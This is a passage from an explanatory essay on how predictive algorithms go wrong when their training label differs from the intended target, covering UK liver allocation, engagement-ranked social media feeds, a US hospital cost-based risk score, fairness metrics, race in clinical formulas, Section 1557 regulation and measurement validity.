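The UK has offered most donated livers through a national ranking since March 2018. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the earlier system, in which regional centres got the livers from their own areas and chose among their patients by estimated need. The new scheme was meant to offer each liver to the patient who would gain the most from it.

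When a liver becomes available, a program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each patient from 28 facts, seven about the donor and 21 about the patient. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and another predicts how long they would survive with this liver. The score is the second prediction minus the first, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

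Let T₀ be the patient's survival in years without a transplant and T₁ survival with one. The gain in life is

E[T₁] − E[T₀]

Both predictions stop at five years, so the score is in effect

E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)]

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain why the limit works against the young. Younger patients are more likely than older ones to survive five years without a transplant, and about as likely to survive five years with one. Their gain within the five years is therefore smaller, and most of what they would gain comes later. Two invented patients show the effect:

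- A 30-year-old would live three of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, which gives a score of 1.5. Over a lifetime, the figures are five years and 35, a gain of 30.
- A 62-year-old would live 1.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, which gives a score of 3. Over a lifetime, the figures are two years and 14, a gain of 12.

The older patient gets the liver, and the total number of life-years is lower by 18.

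The example gives both patients 4.5 years after a transplant because that is close to the real figure for most groups. About 85 per cent of patients survive for five years after the operation. Since predicted survival after a transplant is nearly the same for everyone, it hardly affects the ranking, and Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without one. The earlier system had also ranked patients by need, and the main argument for replacing it was that the new one would consider survival after the transplant.

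The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected to the limit because it would understate the benefit to younger people, but the developers kept it.

A *Financial Times* investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues summarise, brought the issue to a wider public in November 2023. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had learned of the score by accident and found an online calculator that showed how people like her scored. She also discovered that doctors could not override the score and patients could not appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

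Researchers had already found a fault in the algorithm's predictions, separate from the age problem, which came from the label. Attia, Rowe and colleagues criticised the algorithm's results and called for transparency in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (*The Lancet*, 2023). According to Narayanan and colleagues, the algorithm expected a patient with cancer to survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer expected survival on the list means a lower score, and for most of the first three years patients with cancer rarely got livers through the scheme. The developers had used separate models and data for the two groups, which may explain the mistake. They revised the algorithm in 2022 to correct the mistake, but did not remove the five-year limit.

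Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, replied to the *Lancet* critique from two transplant hospitals. According to a reader's comment beneath Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Prasad and colleagues argued that young patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed to lower waiting-list mortality. One of the four, Varuna Aluvihare, also worked on Allen and colleagues' study of the scheme, so the reply was not wholly independent.

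In a later study, *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) used records from the Edinburgh transplant unit to model how the score would rank patients. They write that the scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients. They also report that mortality had become equal across the age range and that fewer people were dying in the short term while they waited.

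Those last two results complicate the case against the score. The five-year limit is a serious mistake if the target is total years of life, but the score does much better if the target is preventing deaths on the waiting list, whatever the patient's age. Critics judge the algorithm by the scheme's stated aim, which was benefit. Some of the fall in deaths may have come from sharing livers nationally, which Narayanan and colleagues suggest as a possible cause alongside better estimates of need.

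The health service has defended the scheme by pointing to its results. Allen and colleagues report that in the scheme's first two years, mortality on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants did not get worse. They add that the service investigates signs that the score may disadvantage some patients. Narayanan and colleagues object that a 2024 paper by the developers discussed the five-year limit but did not mention its effect on younger patients.

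The scheme was still running in 2025, when NHS Blood and Transplant published a monitoring report on its first ninety months. The outcomes tracked include survival at ninety days and at one year after a transplant. Neither measure can detect life-years lost beyond the fifth year, so good results on both would not refute the complaint about age.

### Clicks, replies and what users want to see

Users of Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day, and each person reads a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Social media companies want to keep people entertained so that they will stay and see advertisements. But "entertained" is too vague to rank posts by, so engineers train models to predict measurable reactions.

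According to a list Twitter published, its ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten reactions to a tweet, including whether a user would repost it, reply to it, watch its video or stay on it for at least two minutes. Reactions like these, known as engagement, are the label. If the target is what users find valuable, the label is wrong whenever people react to things they would rather not see.

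*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. The participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for them. As a baseline without the algorithm's ranking, the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

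Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference in answers between the algorithm's selection and the newest tweets, in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers vary. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Participants' answers | Algorithm's selection compared with newest tweets |
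|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the newest tweets, so engagement contains some information about what they want. But engagement fails as a label for political tweets. The algorithm chose angrier ones, and readers wanted these less than the newest ones. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, so a company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users were happier with the ranked feed.

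Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The top tweets were less angry and partisan than under the engagement ranking, mostly because this ranking removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the reader's opponents remained about as common. Ranking this way may therefore reduce hostility but also leave people with fewer opposing views. The exercise is a poor guide to what a platform could do with its full supply of tweets, because each person had only about twenty to rank and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them.

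The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. It also measured feelings immediately after each tweet. Milli and colleagues mention a large experiment that changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on political polarisation up to three months later. Economists have long doubted surveys because what people say they want may not predict what they do. The audit is strong evidence that behaviour and stated preferences differ for political tweets, but treating stated preferences as the true target requires a separate judgement.

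A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X's feed with users' general values. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, asked them about 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to +1 (identical rankings). Their correlation with the values that the algorithm promoted was −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and a repeat of the study found a slightly positive figure for Republicans.

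Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not match theirs, perhaps because they were arguing. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the reactions in the study, yet in X's published weights a predicted reply had counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts like it, argue again, and produce more data that favours showing such posts. The researchers did not test this loop directly, and their data on participants' own reactions came from only 149 people.

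X may have changed since then. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in response to the study in August 2026 that the algorithm no longer favoured replies in that way. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had known angry replies were leading people to see more provocative posts. He said that the previous month it had increased the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold, which cut such content to about a tenth. X did not answer the outlet's questions, and the article does not independently confirm his claim. If Bier is right, X reduced the problem by changing which replies counted most, while still ranking posts by engagement.

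Other platforms have added some direct evidence of what users want. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of experts from seven companies, who agreed that many platforms already use survey answers in ranking and that this can help retain users. Surveys still play a small part because people answer them far less often than they click. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed with a newest-first feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, which suggests that companies do not always have to choose between these goals.

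### Where the five mismatches come from

The five cases differ in why the label doesn't match the target, although the categories overlap. For example, police patrols are also an institution's own decisions, and a feed that responds to angry replies could produce a feedback loop much like PredPol's.

| System | Target | Label | Source of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health-care algorithm | Medical need | Next year's spending | Unequal access to care |
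| Predictive policing | Crime | Recorded incidents | Selective recording, which depends on where police patrol |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Maltreatment | Removal from home | The institution's own decisions |
| UK liver allocation | Years of life gained | Survival within five years | A cut-off in time |
| Engagement-based feeds | Value to the user | Clicks, replies and other reactions | Behaviour that differs from considered preference |

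## The view that these are failures of fairness

People who call the hospital algorithm unfair argue that equally ill patients have an equal claim to a place in the care programme. The score ranked Black patients below White patients who were no sicker, because the health system already spent less on Black patients. By relying on the score, hospitals treated these claims unequally and added to the disadvantage Black patients already faced.

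On this view, who bears an error matters as well as how large it is. If a clerical fault had lowered the scores of a random tenth of patients each year, some sick people would have lost places, but different people each time. The cost label worked against the same people every year, people the health system was already failing.

Obermeyer and colleagues framed the problem in their 2019 study as one of fairness and put "racial bias" in the title. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, went further in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary that *Science* published with the study. She argued that software that never uses race can still discriminate, because its training data reflect a history of segregated hospitals and unequal insurance.

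Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, turn this into a claim about what counts as an explanation. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance to give only one A in a class of fifty, and Mary gets it. Mary got the A because her final was the best and the teacher allowed only one, so a full explanation has to include the grading curve. Saying that she wrote an original and thoughtful final is incomplete, since other students may have done the same.

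The usual tools for explaining a model would show that past costs weighed heavily in a patient's score, but not why Black patients' costs were low. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute the low costs to exclusion, poor access to care and underinvestment in Black communities. If the health system had spent equally on equally ill patients, the same code would not have ranked Black patients lower, so the code alone can't explain why the errors followed racial lines.

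That is a good argument for looking beyond the model, but a hospital can't use it to decide what to fix first. Smart and Kasirzadeh offer a conceptual analysis, with no new data on which causes of the spending gap matter most. They also accept that such explanations require sociological expertise and won't be useful in every case.

### Calibrated on cost, uncalibrated on health

The main test in the 2019 study was calibration, and the algorithm roughly passed it for cost and failed it for health. A little algebra shows why the two results go together. Suppose the health system spends k_W dollars a year per chronic condition on White patients and a smaller amount, k_B, on Black patients. If C is a patient's cost, N the number of conditions and R the score, then

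E[N | R, Black] / E[N | R, White] = (k_W / k_B) × (E[C | R, Black] / E[C | R, White])

When the score is calibrated on cost, the last fraction equals 1. The ratio of conditions is then k_W / k_B, which is greater than 1, so Black patients are sicker at every score. If spending per condition were a fifth lower for Black patients, they would have 25 per cent more conditions at the same score, close to the gap the study found at the programme's cut-off. Real spending is not a fixed amount per condition but, as Coots, Linn and colleagues write in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, accurately predicting cost necessarily leads to a biased allocation when spending differs between equally needy groups.

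The verdict therefore depends on which outcome the auditor picks. To pick one, the auditor must judge what patients have a claim to, and calibration doesn't determine that.

Cost is easy to reject as a target, because hardly anyone thinks patients deserve more nursing merely because they are expensive. The choice of target is harder in lung cancer screening. Some models predict a smoker's chance of developing the disease, and another predicts the years of life that screening would add. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to factors such as income and geography. A model of life-years may therefore give a Black smoker a lower score than a White smoker with the same risk of cancer. Coots and colleagues report this worry as a possible case of label bias. But patients want extra years of life from screening, so an auditor can't dismiss life-years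 as a mere stand-in. Someone has to decide whether an inequality in life expectancy should affect who gets a scan.

### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Auditors also compare groups by selection rate, the share of each group that a system picks, and by error rate. The error rate they use most often is the false negative rate, the share of people who turn out to have the condition whom the system failed to pick.

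An auditor who tested for equal selection rates would have wrongly concluded that the hospital algorithm favoured Black patients. The study's figures imply that roughly 4.5 per cent of Black patients scored above the automatic cut-off, against 2.8 per cent of White patients.

The false negative rate is more informative only if the auditor picks the right condition. An auditor who counted how many high-cost patients the algorithm missed would again have been checking it against the label it was trained on.

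Coots and colleagues object to forcing either rate to be equal, even when the label is sound. They use data from a large American trial of lung cancer screening and an existing risk model. Screening can catch cancer early, but it costs money, causes anxiety and sometimes leads to an invasive biopsy. Experts recommend it for people whose risk is above 2 per cent, which the researchers treat as the point where the expected benefits equal the expected drawbacks. The table shows the results at that threshold, and how far the threshold would have to move for each group to equalise the rates.

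| Group | Share above 2% risk | Threshold that selects 62% of each group | Cancers missed at 2% | Threshold that misses about 15% in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |

Selecting every group at the same rate would mean scanning Asian and Hispanic people at a risk of 1.2 per cent, where the scan is likely to do more harm than good, and turning away Black people at a risk of 2.5 per cent, who would probably benefit. Equalising the rate of missed cancers would move these groups' thresholds in the same directions. The rates differ mainly because the groups' risks differ, so making them equal can harm people in every group.

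This criticism assumes that the risk estimates are right for every group and that one threshold suits everybody. It also fits screening better than a programme with few places, where giving one patient a place denies it to another. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers might want some parity in kidney transplants, even if a healthier Black patient sometimes goes ahead of a sicker White one. They ask policymakers to make that choice openly.

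Equalising rates between groups also leaves a faulty label uncorrected. Suppose two Black patients fall below the cut-off of a cost-based score. One has three chronic conditions and a forecast cost of $30,000. The other has six conditions but a forecast cost of $12,000, because she rarely manages to see a doctor. If a hospital lowers the cut-off for Black patients until the rates match, the racial mix of the programme will change, but the hospital will still select by cost and admit the first patient before the second.

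### Race as an input

Many medical formulas include the patient's race, and doctors disagree about whether they should. In 2020 Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that such formulas may direct attention and resources towards White patients. Others have called for removing race from the formulas altogether.

In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022), the economist Charles Manski argues that removing race from clinical risk assessments would harm patients of all races. Suppose a drug is worth taking when the risk of disease is above 10 per cent. Among patients who are alike in the other facts a doctor uses, the average risk is 9 per cent, but it is 12 per cent in one racial group and 6 per cent in another of equal size. A doctor who knows only the average treats nobody, while one who knows the risk for each group treats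 the first group, which benefits, and not the second. Extra information either improves a decision or leaves it unchanged.

The conclusion holds whether race is a proxy for biology, environment or both, since prediction requires only a statistical association. But the argument rests on the assumptions that doctors want what is best for each patient and that the formula accurately predicts the outcome that matters. Manski also accepts that omitting race could have a social benefit that outweighs the medical loss, though he asks his opponents to show that this benefit exists.

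Coots and colleagues estimated the loss for diabetes screening. Using survey data on about 18,000 American adults, they built two models from age and body mass index and added race to one. The model without race underestimated the risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people. Yet the advice was the same under both models for 94 per cent of people, and including race raised the total benefit of screening by only 0.2 per cent. Most people whose advice changed were close to the threshold, so they had little to gain or lose. The benefit formula was deliberately simplified, but the result suggests that, at least in this case, Manski can be right about the direction of the effect even though the effect is small. Nobody has made a comparable estimate of the harms of using race, such as stigma.

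None of this corrects a formula with the wrong label. Manski quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide for organisations by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues at the University of Chicago. It says that including race may help an algorithm that predicts its ideal target, but an algorithm that predicts a biased stand-in will be biased "*regardless* of the input variables you include".

The hospital algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients without using race, so its other inputs must already have captured most of the spending gap. Adding race could only have made the spending predictions more accurate, and where this changed a Black patient's score, it would usually have lowered it. Leaving race out may have avoided that extra harm, but it could not correct the use of cost as a stand-in for health needs.

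### Four repairs

The *Playbook* begins with an audit. An organisation lists the algorithms it uses, and for each one staff write down what it ought to predict and what it does predict, then compare the ideal outcome between groups at equal scores. If they find bias, they retrain the algorithm or stop using it. Finally, they set up procedures and make someone responsible for catching future cases. According to the passage Manski quotes, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues found algorithms aimed at the wrong target far more often than algorithms that had the right target but predicted it poorly for underserved groups.

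Changing the label is the direct next step after such an audit, and it removed most of the measured gap when the manufacturer tried it. Correction has been slower in heart medicine. The Framingham Risk Score, an early calculator, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. A label that records only part of the target can understate one group's risk even when every entry is correct. Coots and colleagues describe how later researchers added stroke, heart failure and other conditions. A widely used successor then left heart failure out again, and the newer PREVENT equations restored it.

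A third option is to adjust the scores for each group. Kidney function is difficult to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and other facts about the patient. Older equations gave Black patients a higher estimate than otherwise similar White patients, to keep the estimates calibrated in both groups. Critics objected that this made Black patients look healthier than they were and moved them down the transplant queue. Many hospitals responded by using the "White/other" estimate for every patient. According to Coots and colleagues, that estimate typically understates Black patients' kidney function and may have led to inappropriate diagnoses. Researchers later produced a roughly calibrated equation that uses cystatin C, another substance in the blood, instead of race.

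A hospital could correct cost scores in a similar way, by multiplying Black patients' scores by k_W / k_B. That would help on average, but it would apply the same correction to a Black patient with excellent access to care as to one with none, and it would apply no correction to a poor White patient who can't get to a clinic.

The most ambitious repair is to remove the unequal access. This would help people who have no contact with a care programme, and it would also make spending a less biased label. But it takes longer than retraining a model, and no hospital's data team could do it alone. The structural view also doesn't always lead to structural repairs. Smart and Kasirzadeh suggest four remedies for an imaginary hiring model that penalises career breaks. Three of them change the model or its data, by limiting the weight on continuous experience, adding a measure of varied experience,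 and adding successful executives with career breaks to the training data. The fourth is to have people review certain low rankings.

### Where a comparison between groups falls short

An audit can find only differences between the groups it compares. The UK liver score disadvantaged younger patients, and a check for racial bias alone could have missed that. Such a check would also miss any harm to the rural and less-educated patients whom Obermeyer mentioned to the Senate.

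Auditors can add more groups, and an audit by age might well have exposed the liver problem, but more groups will not help when the mismatch harms everyone alike. Suppose two groups are equally ill on average, and a hospital gives each patient a random number as a risk score. At every score, the groups will be equally healthy on average. The score therefore passes a test of calibration between groups, which only compares the groups' health at each score, even though it is useless for predicting need.

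This is a real weakness if fairness between groups is the only standard, but it matters less if comparing groups is a way to find faults. Obermeyer and colleagues found the hospital algorithm's fault by comparing two groups that were likely to differ in how much care they got for the same illness. When such groups have equal scores but unequal health, the label has left something out. The method still requires a second measure closer to the target, such as diagnoses or blood tests. With that measure, an auditor can use knowledge of existing disadvantage to choose which groups to compare.

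### Section 1557 and the legal remedy

The law also gives a practical reason to describe a bad label as discrimination. A patient has no obvious legal complaint that a hospital predicted the wrong quantity, but Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, an American civil rights provision, bars discrimination on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money.

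The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extended this to software in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, contains a general ban on discrimination through such tools. It also requires hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations to make continuing "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the six characteristics. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

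The definition covers software for screening, risk prediction and allocating resources, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI*, so a score used to choose patients for a care programme should fall within it. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that many tools used in health care fall outside the definition.

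The duty to search for tools depends on their inputs, which fits the hospital algorithm badly. A hospital would have had to identify that algorithm because it used age and sex, which is unrelated to the racial harm. The general ban would still apply to a cost-based tool that used none of the six characteristics, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for it. The *Playbook*'s advice to examine the target is better suited to this kind of failure.

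Covered organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025. As the date approached, the American College of Radiology noted that several online compliance resources had disappeared and that HHS was going through a major reorganisation. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity. HHS listed those parts in a notice in the Federal Register (2026) on 2 June and stated that the rest of the rule remained in force. The list does not include the section on decision support tools.

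Two later federal rules left that section in place but weakened the protections around it. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for disparate impact, where a neutral policy burdens one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it, under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Private individuals had been unable to sue on this basis since a 2001 Supreme Court decision (National Law Review, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, 2026), so enforcement had depended on the government.

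A cost-based score is a clear case of disparate impact, since nobody has shown that its makers meant to disadvantage Black patients. LeadingAge notes in *HHS Eliminates Disparate-Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) that the change applies only to Title VI. Whether it also narrows race claims under Section 1557 is unsettled. The Mississippi court used an older statute to interpret Section 1557's ban on sex discrimination, and another court might do the same for race. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, so group comparisons still have some legal use. But a hospital may now face less legal risk if it never looks for a disparity than if it finds one and keeps using the score.

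The July rule also affects repairs because, according to LeadingAge, it removed a provision that had let funding recipients give special consideration to race to reach groups their programmes served poorly. A hospital that adjusts scores by race has therefore lost one explicit legal basis for doing so, but a hospital that switches to a new label without using race does not need that permission.

The second rule concerns what hospitals can learn about the software they buy. On 28 October 2026 the federal office that certifies health software published changes that take effect on 28 December. *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that developers of certified products will no longer have to manage the risks of decision support tools or provide set information about how they work. Hospitals will still have to make reasonable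 efforts to identify tools that use the six characteristics, but they may have to get the details they need through their contracts with developers.

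## The view that these are failures of measurement

People who see these cases as failures of measurement treat the label as a measuring instrument that nobody had tested properly. A laboratory that buys a new blood test first compares its results with those of an established test to find out for which patients the two disagree. The Society of Actuaries, by contrast, evaluated the hospital algorithm by how well it predicted spending, which doesn't show whether spending measures medical need.

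On this view, the racial gap in the scores was a symptom of measurement error. Spending understated the health needs of people with poor access to care, and other labels are inaccurate for other reasons.

### Strokes that never reach the records

Mullainathan and Obermeyer raised the problem in 2017, two years before they and their colleagues published the study of the hospital algorithm. They warned that in health data "neither y nor x is measured perfectly", meaning that the records of both outcomes and inputs are imperfect.

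For example, they used records of 177,825 emergency visits to predict which patients would have a stroke. The predictors included sinusitis and colonoscopy, which have no obvious connection to stroke.

The explanation lies in how a stroke gets into the records. Someone has to have symptoms, go for treatment and then get tested. If S means having a stroke, and we leave false diagnoses aside,

P(recorded stroke | X) = P(S | X) × P(seeks care | S, X) × P(tested and diagnosed | S, seeks care, X)

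Suppose that 2 per cent of people in each of two groups have a stroke. In the first group, 90 per cent of those who have a stroke go to hospital and doctors diagnose 90 per cent of those who go, so the records show a rate of 1.62 per cent. In the second, 60 per cent go and doctors diagnose 70 per cent of them, which gives a recorded rate of 0.84 per cent. A model that predicted the records perfectly would rate the first group as nearly twice as likely to have a stroke.

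People who have had a colonoscopy, or have seen a doctor about their sinuses, are probably more like the first group. A hospital that used the predictions to offer preventive care would then give more of it to people who already use a lot of care. This is why the paper's title refers to "moral hazard", economists' term for the extra care people use when insurance pays for it.

Odd predictors are only a clue to measurement error, since an unexpected association can have a biological cause. To settle the matter, researchers would need to count strokes in a way that doesn't depend on who went to hospital, for instance by scanning the brains of a random sample of people.

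### From a concept to a number

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe this kind of problem in the terms of psychology, education research and political science. Researchers in those fields often study constructs, which are things they can't observe, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. To study a construct, they write down a measurement model, a set of assumptions that links it to something they can record.

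Even measuring a person's height requires assumptions. Whoever does the measuring has to decide whether shoes count, and whether standing height is the right quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair. They also have to make assumptions about the errors. The average of many readings from a good ruler approaches the true height, but the average of heights reported on dating websites doesn't, because both sexes exaggerate, men more often and by more.

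The simplest way to measure socioeconomic status is to use income. This assumes both that status and income are the same thing and that the income figures are correct. The first assumption fails for an artist with a fortune and a small income, even if every figure is right. Hospitals similarly assumed that patients' need for care and the cost of their care were the same thing.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms described in research on algorithmic fairness come directly from such assumptions. Computer scientists mainly test how well a model predicts new cases, whereas social scientists would also test the measurement itself for reliability and construct validity.

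A reliable measure gives similar results when the thing measured hasn't changed. Many American school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Under one such model, Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. But a reliable measure can still be the wrong one. Two clerks who add up the same patient's bills will agree on the total, but it may be a poor guide to how ill the patient is.

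Construct validity is the degree to which a recorded quantity measures the concept it is taken to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

- Face validity means that the results look plausible. Spending has it, since very ill people do tend to cost more, and this may be why few people questioned it.
- Content validity means that the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. Arrest records lack it as a measure of crime because they include false arrests and leave out offences that never led to one.
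- A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with others that researchers have already validated. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score from a model of this kind although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought highly of her.
- A measure lacks discriminant validity if it tracks some other concept. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims but, according to Coston, used as its label any claim that contained an inaccuracy, so honest mistakes counted as well.
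- Predictive validity concerns facts that ought to go with the concept but played no part in building the measure. Obermeyer and colleagues tested it when they compared cost scores with patients' illnesses.
- For hypothesis validity, the measure should support what researchers already believe about the concept. People of low status tend to have worse health, but wealthy students, who have low incomes, are often healthy, which is a hint that income leaves something out. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between this aspect and the previous one is blurred.
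- Consequential validity is about what happens when people use the measure. Where districts judged teachers by test scores, some teachers taught to the test.

Each of these tests requires judgment, and passing one can create false confidence. Scores from COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, would probably agree with scores from other tools, but if those tools also rely on arrests, the agreement is weak evidence that the scores reflect actual crime.

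The categories of validity are also easy to misapply. Only 18 per cent of the patients the hospital algorithm identified were Black, which Jacobs and Wallach present as a threat to discriminant validity. But the algorithm identified a larger share of Black patients than of White patients. The evidence against using cost as the measure comes from comparing how ill Black and White patients were at the same score, which Jacobs and Wallach list under predictive validity.

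Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness itself as a construct. When journalists showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, Northpointe, its maker, replied that defendants rated as high risk were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Both claims can be true, and when the two groups reoffend at different rates, no such system can satisfy both standards of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, which is a question of values, and that the mathematics obscured this from the people affected. Better measurement can't settle a disagreement about values, but it can stop people from mistaking it for a technical one.

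### Why decisions change both the target and the label

The stroke example involves one source of error, the gap between an event and its record. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues add the errors that arise because somebody acts on a prediction, or acted on similar cases in the past. They draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. With the target written as H, as before, its parts are:

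- X, the recorded facts the model uses, and Z, facts that only the human decision-maker has, such as a test a doctor has just run or what a caller said on the phone.
- D, the decision, which a person makes alone or with the algorithm's output.
- H, the target, and Y, the label.

Arrows lead from X and Z to the decision, from the decision to both H and Y, and from H to Y. The last arrow represents measurement. Plain lines join X and Z to H and Y because the direction of causation varies. For example, a habit may cause a disease, and a disease may add entries to a medical record.

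Guerdan and colleagues use the diagram to separate five sources of error. Court software that predicts re-arrest can suffer from all of them.

1. Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between Y and H. Police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people.
2. Intervention effects occur when the decision changes the outcome. A person in jail can't commit a burglary that month.
3. Selective labels are outcomes recorded under only one of the possible decisions. For defendants whom judges detained, nobody knows whether police would have re-arrested them.
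4. Selection bias arises when past decisions depended on X or Z. If judges rarely released people with long criminal records, the model has few such people to learn from.
5. Confounding occurs when something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome. A judge may have released a man because his sister offered him a home, which also made him less likely to reoffend.

Only the first of the five can occur when the decision has no influence on the outcome, as when someone estimates the nutrients in a plate of food. In most systems that organisations use, the decision does influence the outcome, since the point of the prediction is usually to change what happens.

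The intervention affects the label as well as the target, and the two effects can go in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues note that a medical programme can raise a patient's costs while improving the patient's health. For example, a patient might cost $30,000 next year and have three medical crises without the hospital's care programme. With the programme, extra nursing raises the cost to $32,000 and the crises fall to one. If the hospital later retrains its model on costs, patients like this one will look slightly needier than before, but if it retrains on crises, they will look much less needy and may lose their places. The cost and crisis records are both accurate, but neither shows that the patient would have had three crises without the programme.

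The hospital needs to know what would happen to the patient without the programme. Child welfare workers have a similar question, and the developers of the Allegheny tool said they wanted to assess "latent risk" before the county steps in. A bank, by contrast, needs to know the chance that an applicant would default if it made the loan. Guerdan and colleagues cite research by Coston, Mishler and others showing that models built without distinguishing between outcomes with and without intervention underestimate the risk of high-risk people who would respond best to help.

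Researchers have mostly left these complications out of their experiments. Guerdan and colleagues looked at 72 studies of people making decisions with the help of an algorithm. In 66 of them, the experimenters treated the label as the target, gave the person and the model the same facts, and assumed that decisions don't affect outcomes.

The philosopher Eran Tal generalized the point about decisions in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023). Doctors usually want to predict what would happen under a particular course of action, such as sending a patient home untreated, but medical records show what happened under the care each patient got. A model trained on the records therefore predicts a different quantity from the one doctors want, and Tal calls the resulting error target specification bias.

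Tal argues that this bias would remain even if the data were complete and representative and there were no disparities in health. Adding more records wouldn't remove it, because they would also come from treated patients. Tests on held-back records don't expose the bias either.

Tal looks for a remedy in metrology, the science of measurement. An engineer who measures a steel bar on a hot day corrects the reading to the length the bar would have at 20°C, the standard reference temperature. This requires both a definition of length that specifies the temperature and a theory of how steel expands. A hospital predicting a patient's health would likewise have to specify which treatment the prediction assumes, and then estimate the effect of any difference in treatment.

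Better data can cure the problem if they are of the right kind. A randomised trial of a care programme, for example, would show how similar patients fare with and without it. But someone has to decide which comparison matters before designing the trial, and Tal argues that this decision can't come from the data.

### Outcomes that the label leaves out

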